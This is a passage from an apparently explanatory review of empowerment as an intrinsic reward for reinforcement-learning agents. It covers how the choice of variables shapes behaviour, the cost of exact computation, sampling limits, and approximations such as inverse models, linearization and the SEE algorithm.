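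The total power can change which state the agent prefers because the agent may be able to influence several aspects of the future. In the approximation used for the pendulum, each aspect i contributes ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ) bits, where gᵢ is how strongly actions affect it and Pᵢ is its share of the power. Suppose the agent can influence one aspect with a gain of 10 in state X, and two aspects with a gain of 4 each in state Y. With a total power of 0.1, X has 0.50 bits and Y has 0.26. With a total power of 10, X has 3.33 bits and Y has 4.39, so the agent now prefers Y, although the formula and the gains are the same.

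### One ant, two sets of variables

The best recent evidence on the choice of variables comes from Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in a closed arena with a ball it could kick. One policy learned to reach states with high estimated empowerment, and a set of skills then used the options available there.

When the estimate used all 42 features of the state, including joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. Its skills then moved it in different directions from that spot. As in the grid, more places are within reach away from the walls. When the estimate used only the ball's two coordinates, the ant went to the ball, and its skills kicked or dribbled it in different directions. The ball's position was also among the 42 features, but when the estimate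 used all of them, the ant could produce many distinguishable outcomes without touching the ball.

The two settings also had different starting positions. In the ball-only runs, the ball started at the centre of the arena and the ant started fairly close to it, so walking to the ball was nearly the same as walking to the centre. The kicking is therefore better evidence than the walking that the change of variables affected the behaviour.

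Ji and colleagues made similar choices for a robot gripper with three blocks and for Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. In Crafter the agent observes 1,345 numbers at each step, but the estimate used only the 12 that describe its inventory. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over health would include the ability to lower it. The trained agent gathered wood, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. That is impressive for an agent without a task reward, but using only the inventory numbers is a strong hint in a game about gathering and making things.

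They also set the noise and the horizon separately from the variables:

| | Ant, all features | Ant, ball only | Gripper and blocks | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables counted | 42 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of added noise | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | None |
| Discount factor for future states | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Steps to reach an empowered state | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
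| Steps to use a skill | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to looking 100 steps ahead on average, and 0.95 to looking 20 steps ahead.

### Is this reward design under another name?

Choosing the variables is much like designing a reward. To get the ant to play with the ball, a person can add a reward for approaching it or count only the ball's coordinates, and either way the person has decided that the ball matters. Ji and colleagues restricted the variables partly because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. The formula doesn't distinguish meaningless variables from meaningful ones, so people have to make that judgement.

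Counting every variable is still a design choice, even though it seems to involve the least human influence. In the arena, it made the ball almost irrelevant. The effect of including or omitting a variable can also be harder to predict than that of a reward term, because it depends on what else the agent can control.

Defenders of empowerment can reply that these choices are fewer and easier to reuse. A designer who chooses to count the ball's position doesn't have to say where the ball should go, how the ant should approach it or how to weigh progress against effort. The same choice covers kicks in every direction and would still make sense if the ant had wheels instead of legs. By comparison, little of the model-written reward for plugging in a charger could be reused for another task.

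The table partly supports this reply. The three physical simulations used the same discount factor and phase lengths, and only the gripper needed a different noise level. But the variables changed every time, and the move to Crafter also changed the noise, the discount factor and the time for skills. The settings seem to carry over better between similar worlds than between very different ones.

The formula is independent of the world and the agent, but the reward an agent actually receives is much less so. Empowerment plausibly saves design work, but the table lists only the final settings, not the work of choosing them. A study of how people choose variables, horizons and noise levels, like the one Booth and colleagues ran for rewards, would show how much work it saves. For the robot with the charger, "count the charger's position" is quicker to write than the model's reward code, but it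 doesn't specify that the robot should put the charger in the socket.

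## Why does exact empowerment cost so much to compute?

After someone chooses the variables, horizon and noise, the agent still has to compute empowerment, which is a maximum over the infinitely many ways of dividing probability among action sequences. In 1972, Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published an algorithm that finds this maximum to any desired precision for any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. The algorithm takes only a few lines of code, but each iteration has to go through every action sequence.

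### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm needs a table of the probabilities p(o|a,s), the chance of each reading o after each action sequence a from state s. It starts by giving every sequence the same weight p(a), then repeats three steps:

1. Compute how likely each reading is overall, by summing over all sequences: p(o|s) = Σ p(a) p(o|a,s)
2. Measure how distinctive the readings after each sequence are, by summing over all readings: d(a) = Σ p(o|a,s) log₂ [ p(o|a,s) / p(o|s) ]
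3. Raise the weights of the more distinctive sequences: p_new(a) = p(a) × 2ᵈ⁽ᵃ⁾ / Z, where Z makes the new weights add up to 1

The average of d(a), weighted by p(a), is the mutual information under the current weights. It rises towards the empowerment with each round.

When the robot is in the corner of its room and looks one step ahead, each of its five actions starts with a weight of 0.2. Three of them leave it in the corner, so the corner reading has a probability of 0.6, and d for those actions is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits. For the two actions that move it, d is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. The update gives the three actions that leave it in place a weight of 1/9 each and the two moves 1/3 each. This makes the three possible cells equally likely and raises the mutual information from 1.37 bits to its maximum of 1.58. One round was enough because each action has only one possible outcome.

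Noise makes the search longer. Suppose the robot can only stay put or go east, and a worn wheel makes the eastward move fail half the time. With equal weights, d is 0.42 bits for staying and 0.21 for going east, because a robot that hasn't moved might have tried to. The first update changes the weights to 0.54 and 0.46, and later updates move them toward 0.6 and 0.4, where the mutual information is 0.322 bits.

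Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, describe a rule for when to stop. If the last update multiplied no weight by more than 2ᵃ, the result is within *a* bits of the true capacity. This rule is cautious, guaranteeing only that the error is below about 0.1 bits after one round with the worn wheel, when the actual error is less than 0.005 bits. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 bits takes eleven rounds.

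Keeping the equal weights would avoid the repetition but can give badly wrong values. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same outcome. The agent can reliably choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but equal weights give a mutual information of only 0.08 bits. Longer horizons can make this worse. In another of their examples, the agent always has two distinct options, but most long sequences end in a trap. Over five steps, equal weights give 0.19 bits instead of 1.

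### How much work is one value?

Each round goes through the whole table, so the time it takes is proportional to the number of sequences, m, times the number of readings, n. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) gives the classic bound on the number of rounds: after t rounds, the error is at most about log₂(m)/t bits. To get within 0.01 bits, the robot needs at most about 460 rounds for its 25 two-step sequences and 2,300 for its 9,765,625 ten-step sequences. This limit grows only fivefold when the number of sequences grows by a factor of almost 400,000.

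The algorithm often converges much faster than this bound. With the worn wheel, the remaining error in the weights shrinks by more than a third each round. Convergence is slow when the best distribution gives no weight to some sequences that are exactly as distinctive as the ones it uses. For a fixed tolerance ε, Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of log(m)/ε. The main difficulty is still the number of sequences, because each round has to cover all of them.

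The table below adds a body with 12 joints. A motor can push each joint forwards, push it backwards or leave it alone, so the body has 3¹², or 531,441, possible actions at every step.

| Steps ahead | Sequences, grid robot | Cells in reach on open floor | Sequences, 12-joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 531,441 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ |

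A computer that handled a billion billion sequences per second would need about 6 × 10³¹ years to go through all the sequences in the last entry once. The calculation would finish in principle, whereas some idealized curiosity rewards cannot be computed by any algorithm.

Pinto and Ribeiro measured how long such a calculation takes on current hardware for a communication channel that randomly deletes bits from a message. A 29-bit message has 537 million possible inputs, which is between the number of action sequences the grid robot has over twelve steps and the number it has over thirteen. In the slowest cases, one round took about 400 seconds on a graphics processor, and a single capacity value took five days. For 31-bit messages, a round took up to 2,500 seconds, and they accepted a tenfold larger error in the hardest cases.

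In 2010 the longest messages that researchers could handle this way had 17 bits. The progress since then would let the grid robot look about six steps further ahead. The gain may be smaller, because the deletion channel is so regular that Pinto and Ribeiro could recompute probabilities from small tables instead of storing trillions of them, and a robot's physics may not allow the same shortcut.

### Where does the cost come from?

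The most obvious reason is the horizon. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calculates empowerment exactly by listing every action sequence separately for each state, and notes that each additional step multiplies the length of the list by the number of available actions. Replacing fixed sequences with skills that react to what happens makes the list even longer. Even if a skill only assigns one of five actions to each of the room's 25 cells, there are 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, possible skills. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) calls direct optimization over distributions of such policies intractable.

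The number of readings grows with the number of variables. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, the same size as the robot's room. The passenger can be at any of four stops or in the taxi, and their destination can be any of the four stops, so the 25 positions become 500 states. The extra computation was worthwhile because the pick-up and drop-off points stood out as highly empowered without any reward for reaching them. But 500 states is still tiny compared with the simulated ant, which has 42 features. If we divided each feature into ten levels, there would be 10⁴² combinations.

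An agent can sample some of the readings instead of listing them all, as Jung and colleagues did for continuous worlds. However, the program must calculate how likely each sampled reading would have been under every other sequence, so the number of calculations per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With 100 samples per sequence, the grid robot's three-step calculation would need about 1.6 million probabilities, and the ten-step one about 10¹⁶. Jung and colleagues typically looked three or five steps ahead.

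These calculations assume that the probabilities are already known. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent usually doesn't know them, and that learning an accurate model of the world is itself difficult. Jung and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each pair of a state variable and an action. A robot with two coordinates and five actions would need ten such models, but the 12-joint body would need almost 13 million if its state consists of an angle and a speed for each joint.

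Errors in the model also carry over into the reward. Jung and colleagues predicted several steps ahead by feeding the average of each prediction into the next, which tends to understate the noise. They considered this error negligible over their short horizons, but over longer ones it could make an agent seem more in control than it is.

Trying the sequences in the real world instead of using a model is impractical. A physical robot taking ten actions a second would need 113 days to try every ten-step sequence once from a single starting cell, not counting the time to return it to that cell after each try.

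Finally, a reward function has to supply a value at every state the agent visits. In a 25-cell room, the agent can compute 25 values once and look them up afterwards. A body with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a million training steps may require a million separate calculations. If the agent is still learning its model, each improvement also makes the old values outdated.

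These computational demands explain why exact empowerment has mostly been used in small environments. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) call channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute". They used an approximation even for single actions in small grid worlds with keys and doors. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work that maximized empowerment at scale with many continuous variables. The ant that learned to kick a ball also used an estimate of empowerment.

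### Why are predictable worlds easier?

If the agent knows exactly where each action sequence leads, as on the grid, it only has to count the states it can reach. It can mark the cells it reaches in one step, then the new cells it reaches from those, and so on. On open floor, ten rounds of this take 905 look-ups and find 221 cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 221, or 7.79 bits. The 9,765,625 possible sequences lead to the same 221 cells, and an average of about 44,000 sequences end in each cell.

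Counting also becomes impractical when there are many states. Suppose each action turns each of the 12 joints one notch in either direction or leaves it in place. After ten steps, each joint can be in any of 21 positions, so the body has 21¹², or about 7 × 10¹⁵, possible poses.

But this example doesn't require counting the sequences. If the joints don't affect each other, their capacities add up to 12 × log₂ 21, or 52.7 bits. A large number of sequences therefore doesn't by itself make empowerment hard to compute. The calculation becomes hard when the parts interact, as they do in a real body, where swinging one leg shifts the weight on the others and the floor blocks some movements. Several approximations assume a simpler structure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, treats the effects of actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian.

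### How many samples does it take?

An agent without a model could instead estimate mutual information from records of what it did and what it then observed. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what such records can guarantee. They considered any method that takes N independent samples and reports a number that is, with 99% confidence, no higher than the true mutual information, whatever distribution the samples come from. With a probability of at least 96%, such a method reports no more than

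2 ln N + 5

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose an agent records N readings and no two are the same. There might be infinitely many possible readings, or only a few times N², since N draws from a set of that size usually contain no repeats, as in the birthday problem. A method that must not overstate the mutual information has to allow for the smaller set, whose entropy is only a little more than 2 ln N. Mutual information can't be higher than entropy, so the method can't report more than that.

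An empowerment of 20 bits, enough to choose reliably among about a million outcomes, is 13.86 nats. Since 2 ln N + 5 reaches 13.86 when N is 85, the theorem only rules out certifying 20 bits with fewer than 85 samples, which is a low minimum. The exponential growth matters at larger values, because every extra bit multiplies the minimum by the square root of 2. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 9 × 10¹³ samples.

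McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter limit of ln N, under which 20 bits would require 2²⁰ (1,048,576) samples. This limit applies when the method knows the joint distribution of the two variables exactly but can only sample each variable separately, a setting they call "arguably awkward". A million samples is therefore not a general minimum for 20 bits.

Assumptions about the distribution can remove the limit. If each reading must be one of a room's 25 cells, the mutual information never exceeds 4.64 bits, and the agent can count how often each outcome occurs. If a joint's movements and the sensor's noise are both normally distributed, the agent only has to estimate two variances.

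An agent has another advantage that the theorem doesn't assume. It chooses its own actions, so it knows exactly how much entropy they have. It then only has to show that the sequence it chose can be identified from the outcome, which takes far fewer samples. Suppose the agent picks among 2²⁰ sequences with equal probability, and a program that sees only the outcome always gives 99% probability to the right one. By a formula in McAllester and Stratos, 10,000 tests of this program would be enough to certify about 19.5 bits with 99% confidence. Such a program is hard to find, and in a noisy world there may not be one.

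Estimates can also be accurate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos tested several methods on artificial data with a true mutual information of 106 nats, or 153 bits. Their own method, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another, gave 104 nats after 384,000 samples. The other six methods gave between 5 and 62 nats. However, McAllester and Stratos tuned every method using the correct answer, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't have. The theorem is a serious obstacle for anyone who needs proof that an agent has a lot of control over an arbitrary world. It matters less for a reward, which mostly has to rank states in the right order.

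### One empowerment value and one dense reward value

The table below compares rough operation counts for a noisy world. It assumes ten rounds of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, five operations for each entry in the probability table, 25 possible readings for the grid robot and 1,000 for the 12-joint body. The last column assumes a processor that performs ten trillion operations a second. The figures exclude the computation needed to learn or run the model that supplies the probabilities.

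| | One dense reward value | One exact empowerment value | A million empowerment values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid robot, 2 steps | About 5 operations | 31,000 operations | 3 milliseconds |
| Grid robot, 10 steps | About 5 | 12 billion | 20 minutes |
| 12-joint body, 1 step | About 30 | 27 billion | 44 minutes |
| 12-joint body, 2 steps | About 30 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 45 years |
| 12-joint body, 10 steps | About 30 | 9 × 10⁶¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ years |

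The dense reward for the 12-joint body is like the simulated infant's. Somebody has to design it, but even a large automated search for a reward would take less computation than exact empowerment. Reward Design Agent used a billion environment steps to find a reward for one tabletop task. If each step took a million operations, the whole search would take 10¹⁵ operations, less than a tenth of what it takes to compute a single two-step empowerment value for the 12-joint body.

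The difference grows as bodies become more complicated. A thirteenth joint would add two operations to the dense reward calculation but multiply the number of ten-step action sequences by 59,049.

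## How is empowerment approximated, and what does each approximation lose?

Researchers avoid listing every action sequence by trying only some of them, training a neural network to guess which sequence led to a result, treating the physics as linear, or counting learned skills instead of sequences. These methods need much less computation, but each can miss some of the control the agent has.

### Trying a sample of the sequences

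In a deterministic world, counting the outcomes an agent can reach is enough to measure its empowerment. This doesn't require trying every action sequence, because a single visit proves that an outcome is reachable. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) therefore had an agent simulate randomly chosen action sequences and count the different places where they ended, a method they named sparse sampling.

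One empowerment-maximising agent acted in a world of blocks and had twelve actions for moving, digging and building. Looking 15 steps ahead, it had about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ possible action sequences. It simulated only 1,000 of them from each state that its next action could lead to, or about 180,000 simulated steps per decision. This was enough to produce some purposeful-looking behaviour. When the agent could climb, it dug holes and built staircases, and when a stream of lava divided its world, it usually placed a block over the lava and crossed.

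Sampling tends to miss rare outcomes. If a random sequence leads to outcome s with probability p(s), then m samples find, on average,

Σ [ 1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ ]

different outcomes. With ten equally likely outcomes, 100 samples almost certainly find them all. If one outcome has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 100 samples find only 6.7 on average, which gives about 2.75 bits instead of 3.32.

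On the grid, only one of the 9,765,625 ten-step sequences takes the robot ten cells north, so a random sample of 1,000 sequences would include it about once in 10,000 tries. The estimate mostly reflects outcomes that are nearby or reachable by many routes. Salge and colleagues see an advantage in this, since an agent is less likely to lose access to a place it can reach in many ways. The randomness also helped their agent leave spots where every move seemed to make things worse. But sampling is likely to miss an outcome that requires one precise sequence, such as opening a combination lock.

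The method also needs an accurate simulator and a deterministic environment. If the same action sequence can lead to different states, counting those states overstates the agent's control.

### Guessing the action from its result

Mohamed and Rezende found a way to estimate empowerment when actions have random outcomes, without a model of the world. They trained an inverse model, a neural network that predicts a sequence of actions from the states before and after it. If the predictions are accurate, the actions must have made a recognizable difference to the state.

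For a sequence A that starts in state s and ends in state S′, the mutual information is

I(A;S′|s) = E[ log₂ p(a|s,s′) − log₂ p(a|s) ]

The agent knows p(a|s), the probability with which it chooses each sequence. It doesn't know p(a|s,s′), the true probability that sequence a was the one that led to s′. Let q(a|s,s′) be the inverse model's guess. Adding and subtracting its logarithm gives

I(A;S′|s) = E[ log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ p(a|s) ] + E[ log₂ ( p(a|s,s′) / q(a|s,s′) ) ]

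The last term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the guesses are from the true probabilities. It is zero for a perfect model and never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

I(A;S′|s) ≥ E[ log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ p(a|s) ]

The robot in the corner of its room picks among five actions with equal probability, and three of them leave it there. When the robot hasn't moved, a perfect inverse model gives each of those three a probability of 1/3, and the bound equals the true mutual information, 1.37 bits. If the model instead gives 0.8 to staying put and 0.1 to each of the two bumps into a wall, the bound falls to 0.93 bits. With an untrained model that always gives every action 0.2, the bound is 0 bits. A low bound can therefore mean that the agent has little control or that the model is poor.

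Training the model only requires examples of what the agent did and what happened. Belikov explains that inferring the action is usually easier than predicting the next state, because few actions could have caused a given change, whereas many states may follow an action.

Computing empowerment also requires finding the way of choosing action sequences that maximizes mutual information. Mohamed and Rezende trained a second network to favour sequences that are easy to identify with the inverse model, much as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm raises the weights of distinctive sequences. A further network learns to predict empowerment from the state alone. After training, one pass through this network gives an estimate, but prediction errors can put it above or below the bound.

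The inverse model predicts one action at a time, so for ten steps with five possible actions at each step, it produces 50 probabilities instead of one for each of the 9,765,625 possible sequences.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their five-step empowerment estimates with exact values in rooms with at most 400 states. Although the networks received only images of the rooms, their estimates were highest in the same places as the exact values, and in a two-room layout they explained 90% of the variation.

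Later results on harder problems were worse. Ji and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, because no public code existed, and tried it on the simulated ant with a horizon of 30 steps. Training was unstable, and the ant barely moved. Errors in the inverse model changed which sequences the agent tried, which spoiled the data for further training. Their version also failed to identify the upright position of a simple pendulum as highly empowered.

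### Two switches and one lamp

Applying the bound to one action at a time takes even less computation. The reward is then log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s), where π is the policy. This reward can miss all the control an agent gets from combining actions.

Suppose a lamp has two switches and lights up only if exactly one of them is up, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A robot sets the left switch, then the right one, and then the power comes on. The robot's only sensor detects whether the lamp is lit.

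| Left switch | Right switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If the robot sets each switch at random, the lamp is on half the time whichever way the left switch is set, and the same is true of the right switch. Each action alone therefore has 0 bits of mutual information with the lamp, and an estimate that adds up single actions gives 0. But the two actions together determine whether the lamp is on, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

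The estimate of zero depends on the setup. If the robot's sensor also reports the left switch's position, the right switch alone controls the lamp, and the estimate assigns it the full bit. If the robot always leaves the right switch down, the estimate assigns the full bit to the left switch.

Even if the inverse model predicts both actions, the bound is still 0 when it predicts them independently. When the lamp is lit, each switch is up half the time, so such a model gives all four combinations a probability of 1/4. Mohamed and Rezende avoided this by conditioning the prediction of each action on the actions before it. Their kind of model can give a probability of 1/2 to each of the two combinations that light the lamp, which makes the bound log₂ (1/2) − log₂ (1/4) = 1 bit.

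### Treating the physics as linear

A robot's motors usually apply continuous forces, and small changes in force often have roughly proportional effects. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compute empowerment without listing action sequences. The method predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing, then calculates how much a small push at each moment would change the result.

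Take a cart at rest on a track. At each of two steps, a push changes its speed by the amount of the push, and the cart then moves by its new speed. After pushes a₁ and a₂,

position = 2a₁ + a₂

speed = a₁ + a₂

The early push has more effect on the position because the cart coasts for longer after it. These four coefficients form a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into independent directions of control. One direction is two pushes the same way, and the other is a push one way followed by a push back. If the noise in each sensor reading has a variance of 1, the gains gᵢ (the squared singular values) are 6.85 and 0.15.

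As before, a direction with power Pᵢ contributes ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ) bits. The best division of a fixed total is

Pᵢ = μ − 1/gᵢ, or 0 if that is negative

with μ chosen so that the shares add up to the total. Engineers call this water-filling, because it resembles pouring water to a level μ over an uneven floor of height 1/gᵢ. With a total power of 5, all of it goes to the strong direction, giving 2.57 bits. With a total of 10, the weak direction gets 1.65 and the empowerment is 3.09 bits. An equal split would give only 2.97.

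This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible sequences. For a body with 12 joints, each with an angle and a speed, and a horizon of ten steps, the matrix has 24 rows and 120 columns. Decomposing it takes roughly a million operations, compared with about 10⁶² for the exact method with three settings per joint. According to Tiomkin and colleagues, the decomposition is straightforward for up to a few hundred dimensions.

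The method was tested on a pendulum whose motor could produce only about a tenth of the torque needed to hold it sideways. The agent looked half a second ahead and always chose the action that led to the most empowered next state. It swung the pendulum back and forth until the pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, and then kept it there. The same rule balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. In both experiments, the agent knew the equations of motion.

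The linear approximation fails when small and large actions have different kinds of effects. For example, if an ant stands one step away from a ball, no tiny movement of its legs touches the ball. The method then estimates that the ant has no control over the ball, although the ant could walk up and kick it. Next to a wall, the method can instead overestimate control, because the effect of a small push may suggest that a larger one would carry the agent through the wall.

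The method can also miss the effects of combined actions, as in the lamp example. To turn a parked car, the driver has to both steer and accelerate. The car's change of direction depends on the product of the two actions, so when both are at zero, a small change in only one has no effect. Linearizing around the parked car therefore gives no control over its direction. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that their step-by-step rule could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot, and expect it would need to be combined with learning and task-specific goals.

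A related method, LatentGCE, trains a network to encode states and actions so that the relation between them becomes approximately linear. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it correctly assigned high empowerment to the upright pendulum and the middle of a box. But it needs data from many different action sequences, which is hard to provide for complicated bodies. The ant trained with it barely moved when empowerment covered all its variables. When empowerment covered only the ball, the ant sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where it should have had less control over it.

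*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the linear method to several agents. Each agent treats the others' possible actions as noise and divides its power by water-filling. Each division changes the noise for the other agents, so the agents repeat the calculation in turn until the divisions converge. The computation per round grows with the square of the number of agents rather than exponentially.

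In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. When one pendulum's motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to reach the top and hold the other back, but with similar motors both could reach it. In another experiment, 125 simulated agents that would normally all align, like birds in a flock, split into two streams heading in opposite directions. The approximation treats neighbours' actions as random, so it gives an agent no credit for predicting them.

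### Potential and effective empowerment

Potential empowerment is the most control any set of skills could give an agent from a particular state, while effective empowerment is the control a given set provides. The robot can reach all 25 cells of its five-by-five room within four steps of the centre, so its potential empowerment there is 4.64 bits for that horizon. If it has only four skills, each leading to a different corner, its effective empowerment is 2 bits, or 0 if training went badly and all four lead to the same corner.

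Effective empowerment never exceeds potential empowerment, so an agent can learn some skills, measure how much control they give it, and use the result as a conservative estimate of its potential empowerment. This estimate depends on the agent's training as well as its situation, so a state can appear to offer few options only because the agent hasn't practised there.

### Skills Estimate Empowerment

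In October 2026, Ji and colleagues published Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), the algorithm based on this idea that produced the ball-kicking ant. SEE trains two policies. The potential policy searches for states with many options, and the skill policy carries out skills from there. Each skill has a code z, a list of 2 to 16 numbers that represents a direction.

A classifier learns to recognize skills from their results. It gives a code the score

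f(s₀,s′,z) = z · (φ(s′) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

where s₀ is the state in which the skill began, s′ is a later state, and φ is a network that places states on a kind of map. The score is high if the agent has moved across this map in the direction of z. In training, the classifier has to pick out the code that the agent actually followed from a large batch of codes.

One round of SEE works as follows:

1. The potential policy controls the agent for 100 steps. The state it reaches becomes s₀.
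2. The program picks a random code z, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the attempt.
3. The classifier trains on the states that the skills reached.
4. The skill policy trains on a reward equal to the score of its own code minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over 1,024 codes, including its own. The reward is high when the result points to this skill and not to others.
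5. To estimate the empowerment of a state, the program takes the predicted reward of eight random skills that start there and averages them.
6. The potential policy trains on this average as its reward.

Switching policies midway through each attempt ensures that the agent practises skills where it will need to evaluate them. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate attempts, the ant no longer reached the centre of the arena and the gripper didn't reliably reach the blocks.

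Computing one empowerment value for the ant takes about 15 million operations, by a rough count based on the network sizes. That is over 100,000 times as many as the infant's dense reward takes, but about a billionth of the number needed for the exact two-step calculation for a 12-joint body.

In return, SEE loses several guarantees. Comparing 1,024 codes limits the skill reward to 10 bits, however much control the agent has. Ji and colleagues' proof that each round increases the true mutual information assumes a perfect classifier, which they acknowledge they don't have in practice. For the ant and the gripper, they also trained the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path, because a version tied to the skill's starting state overfitted in the ant runs with all variables. That version detected tiny differences between skills and gave high values while the ant hardly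 moved.

A more flexible classifier had a similar problem. Its estimates for the ant with all variables were higher than SEE's, but the ant covered less of the arena. In the ball-only runs, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 cells, compared with 539 under SEE. A rising estimate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has gained useful control.

### What did SEE achieve, and at what cost?

In the survival game Crafter, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards. The agents made tools and fought off enemies, and early in training some built shelters from plants and crafting tables. They didn't need a separate reward for staying alive, because a dead agent has no empowerment.

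One test in Crafter makes it less clear that agents do better because their estimate of empowerment is better. The subtracted term in the skill reward tends to discourage exploration, so SEE leaves it out for the first 30% of training and then phases it in. When Ji and colleagues left it out throughout, the agents unlocked more than nine achievements, but the resulting number was no longer a lower bound on empowerment. When they included it from the start, which preserves the bound, the agents unlocked far fewer.

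For the ant and the gripper, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with LatentGCE and with Mohamed and Rezende's method. SEE reached the centre, the ball or the blocks more reliably than either. The other methods sometimes disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them. The comparisons are useful, but Ji and colleagues had to adapt both methods themselves, and the original developers might have got better results with them.

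The paper's text says the Crafter agents trained for one billion environment steps, but its table of settings lists two billion. The second figure fits the schedule for the subtracted term, which runs from 600 million to 1.6 billion steps. The stated count also leaves out 0.9 extra simulator steps for every ordinary one, in which the program copied a state and tried fresh skills from it to train the classifier. With these added to the two billion, a complete run took about 3.8 billion steps.

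| Training | Source of the reward | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infant learning to roll | Written by people | 1 million |
| Gripper and blocks, one run | SEE | 100 million |
| Humanoid, complete search by Reward Design Agent | Written by a language model | 400 million |
| Ant, one run | SEE | 500 million |
| Crafter, one run | SEE | 3.8 billion |

The table is only a rough guide, because the bodies and worlds differ and a run of SEE produces a set of skills. Still, training one ant took more steps than an entire automated search for a humanoid's reward. A physical robot couldn't use the Crafter procedure, because nobody can copy the state of the real world and try several skills from exactly the same point.

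### Learning from recordings

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that estimates empowerment without new steps in the environment. The method learns from recordings of single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. These recordings don't include which skill the agent was carrying out, so a classifier like SEE's can't be trained on them.

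The method instead invents 50 skills and predicts where each would lead. For each skill, it learns the probability of finding the agent in a state s⁺ at a random later time, using the rule

p(s⁺|s,a) = (1 − γ) × [s⁺ = s] + γ × E[ p(s⁺|s′) ]

The bracket is 1 if s⁺ is the current state and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state in the recording. The rule lets the method join transitions from different recordings into routes that no recording contains in full. A policy then learns to make the 50 skills lead to states that are as easy to tell apart as possible. The empowerment estimate measures how well those states can be told apart. With 50 skills, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.

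Garg and colleagues could not compute exact values in the continuous test worlds, so they checked whether the estimates were plausible. For an ant in a maze, empowerment was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. For an ant with a ball, it was highest close to the ball and dropped just after a kick. Empowerment fell sharply at the entrance to a teleporter with a random exit, as it should when the agent can't influence where it ends up.

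They also adapted four existing estimators to work with recordings, but none produced a comparable map. Three measured the influence of single actions, the kind of estimate that fails for the lamp. That may not be why they failed here, since errors in their learned models also distorted the results.

The main danger is that the method may underestimate empowerment where the recorded data covers few of the available actions. A penalty keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, because predictions about untried actions are unreliable. In one set of recordings, the ant mostly dribbled whenever it was near the ball. With a penalty ten times the usual one, all the learned skills dribbled there too, and the map showed low empowerment exactly at the ball.

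To find out whether the estimates help an agent explore, Garg and colleagues froze the trained estimator and used it to give a bonus to agents learning to reach goals with a sparse reward. The bonus depended on the highest empowerment estimated during an attempt, so agents didn't lose it by leaving an empowered state. The tests covered nine combinations of task and recordings, involving mazes, the ball and a robot arm with a cube. Agents with the bonus learned faster and performed better than those without it on five combinations, and did about equally well on the other four, including both that used the ball.

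It is hard to say how much interaction this saved, because Garg and colleagues published learning curves for the agents that used the estimator but no figure for the steps saved. The estimator itself needed no interaction beyond what it took to collect the recordings beforehand. They also tried three weights for the bonus on each combination and reported the best one, so finding a good weight took additional steps.

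## Are curiosity and novelty rewards cheaper to compute?

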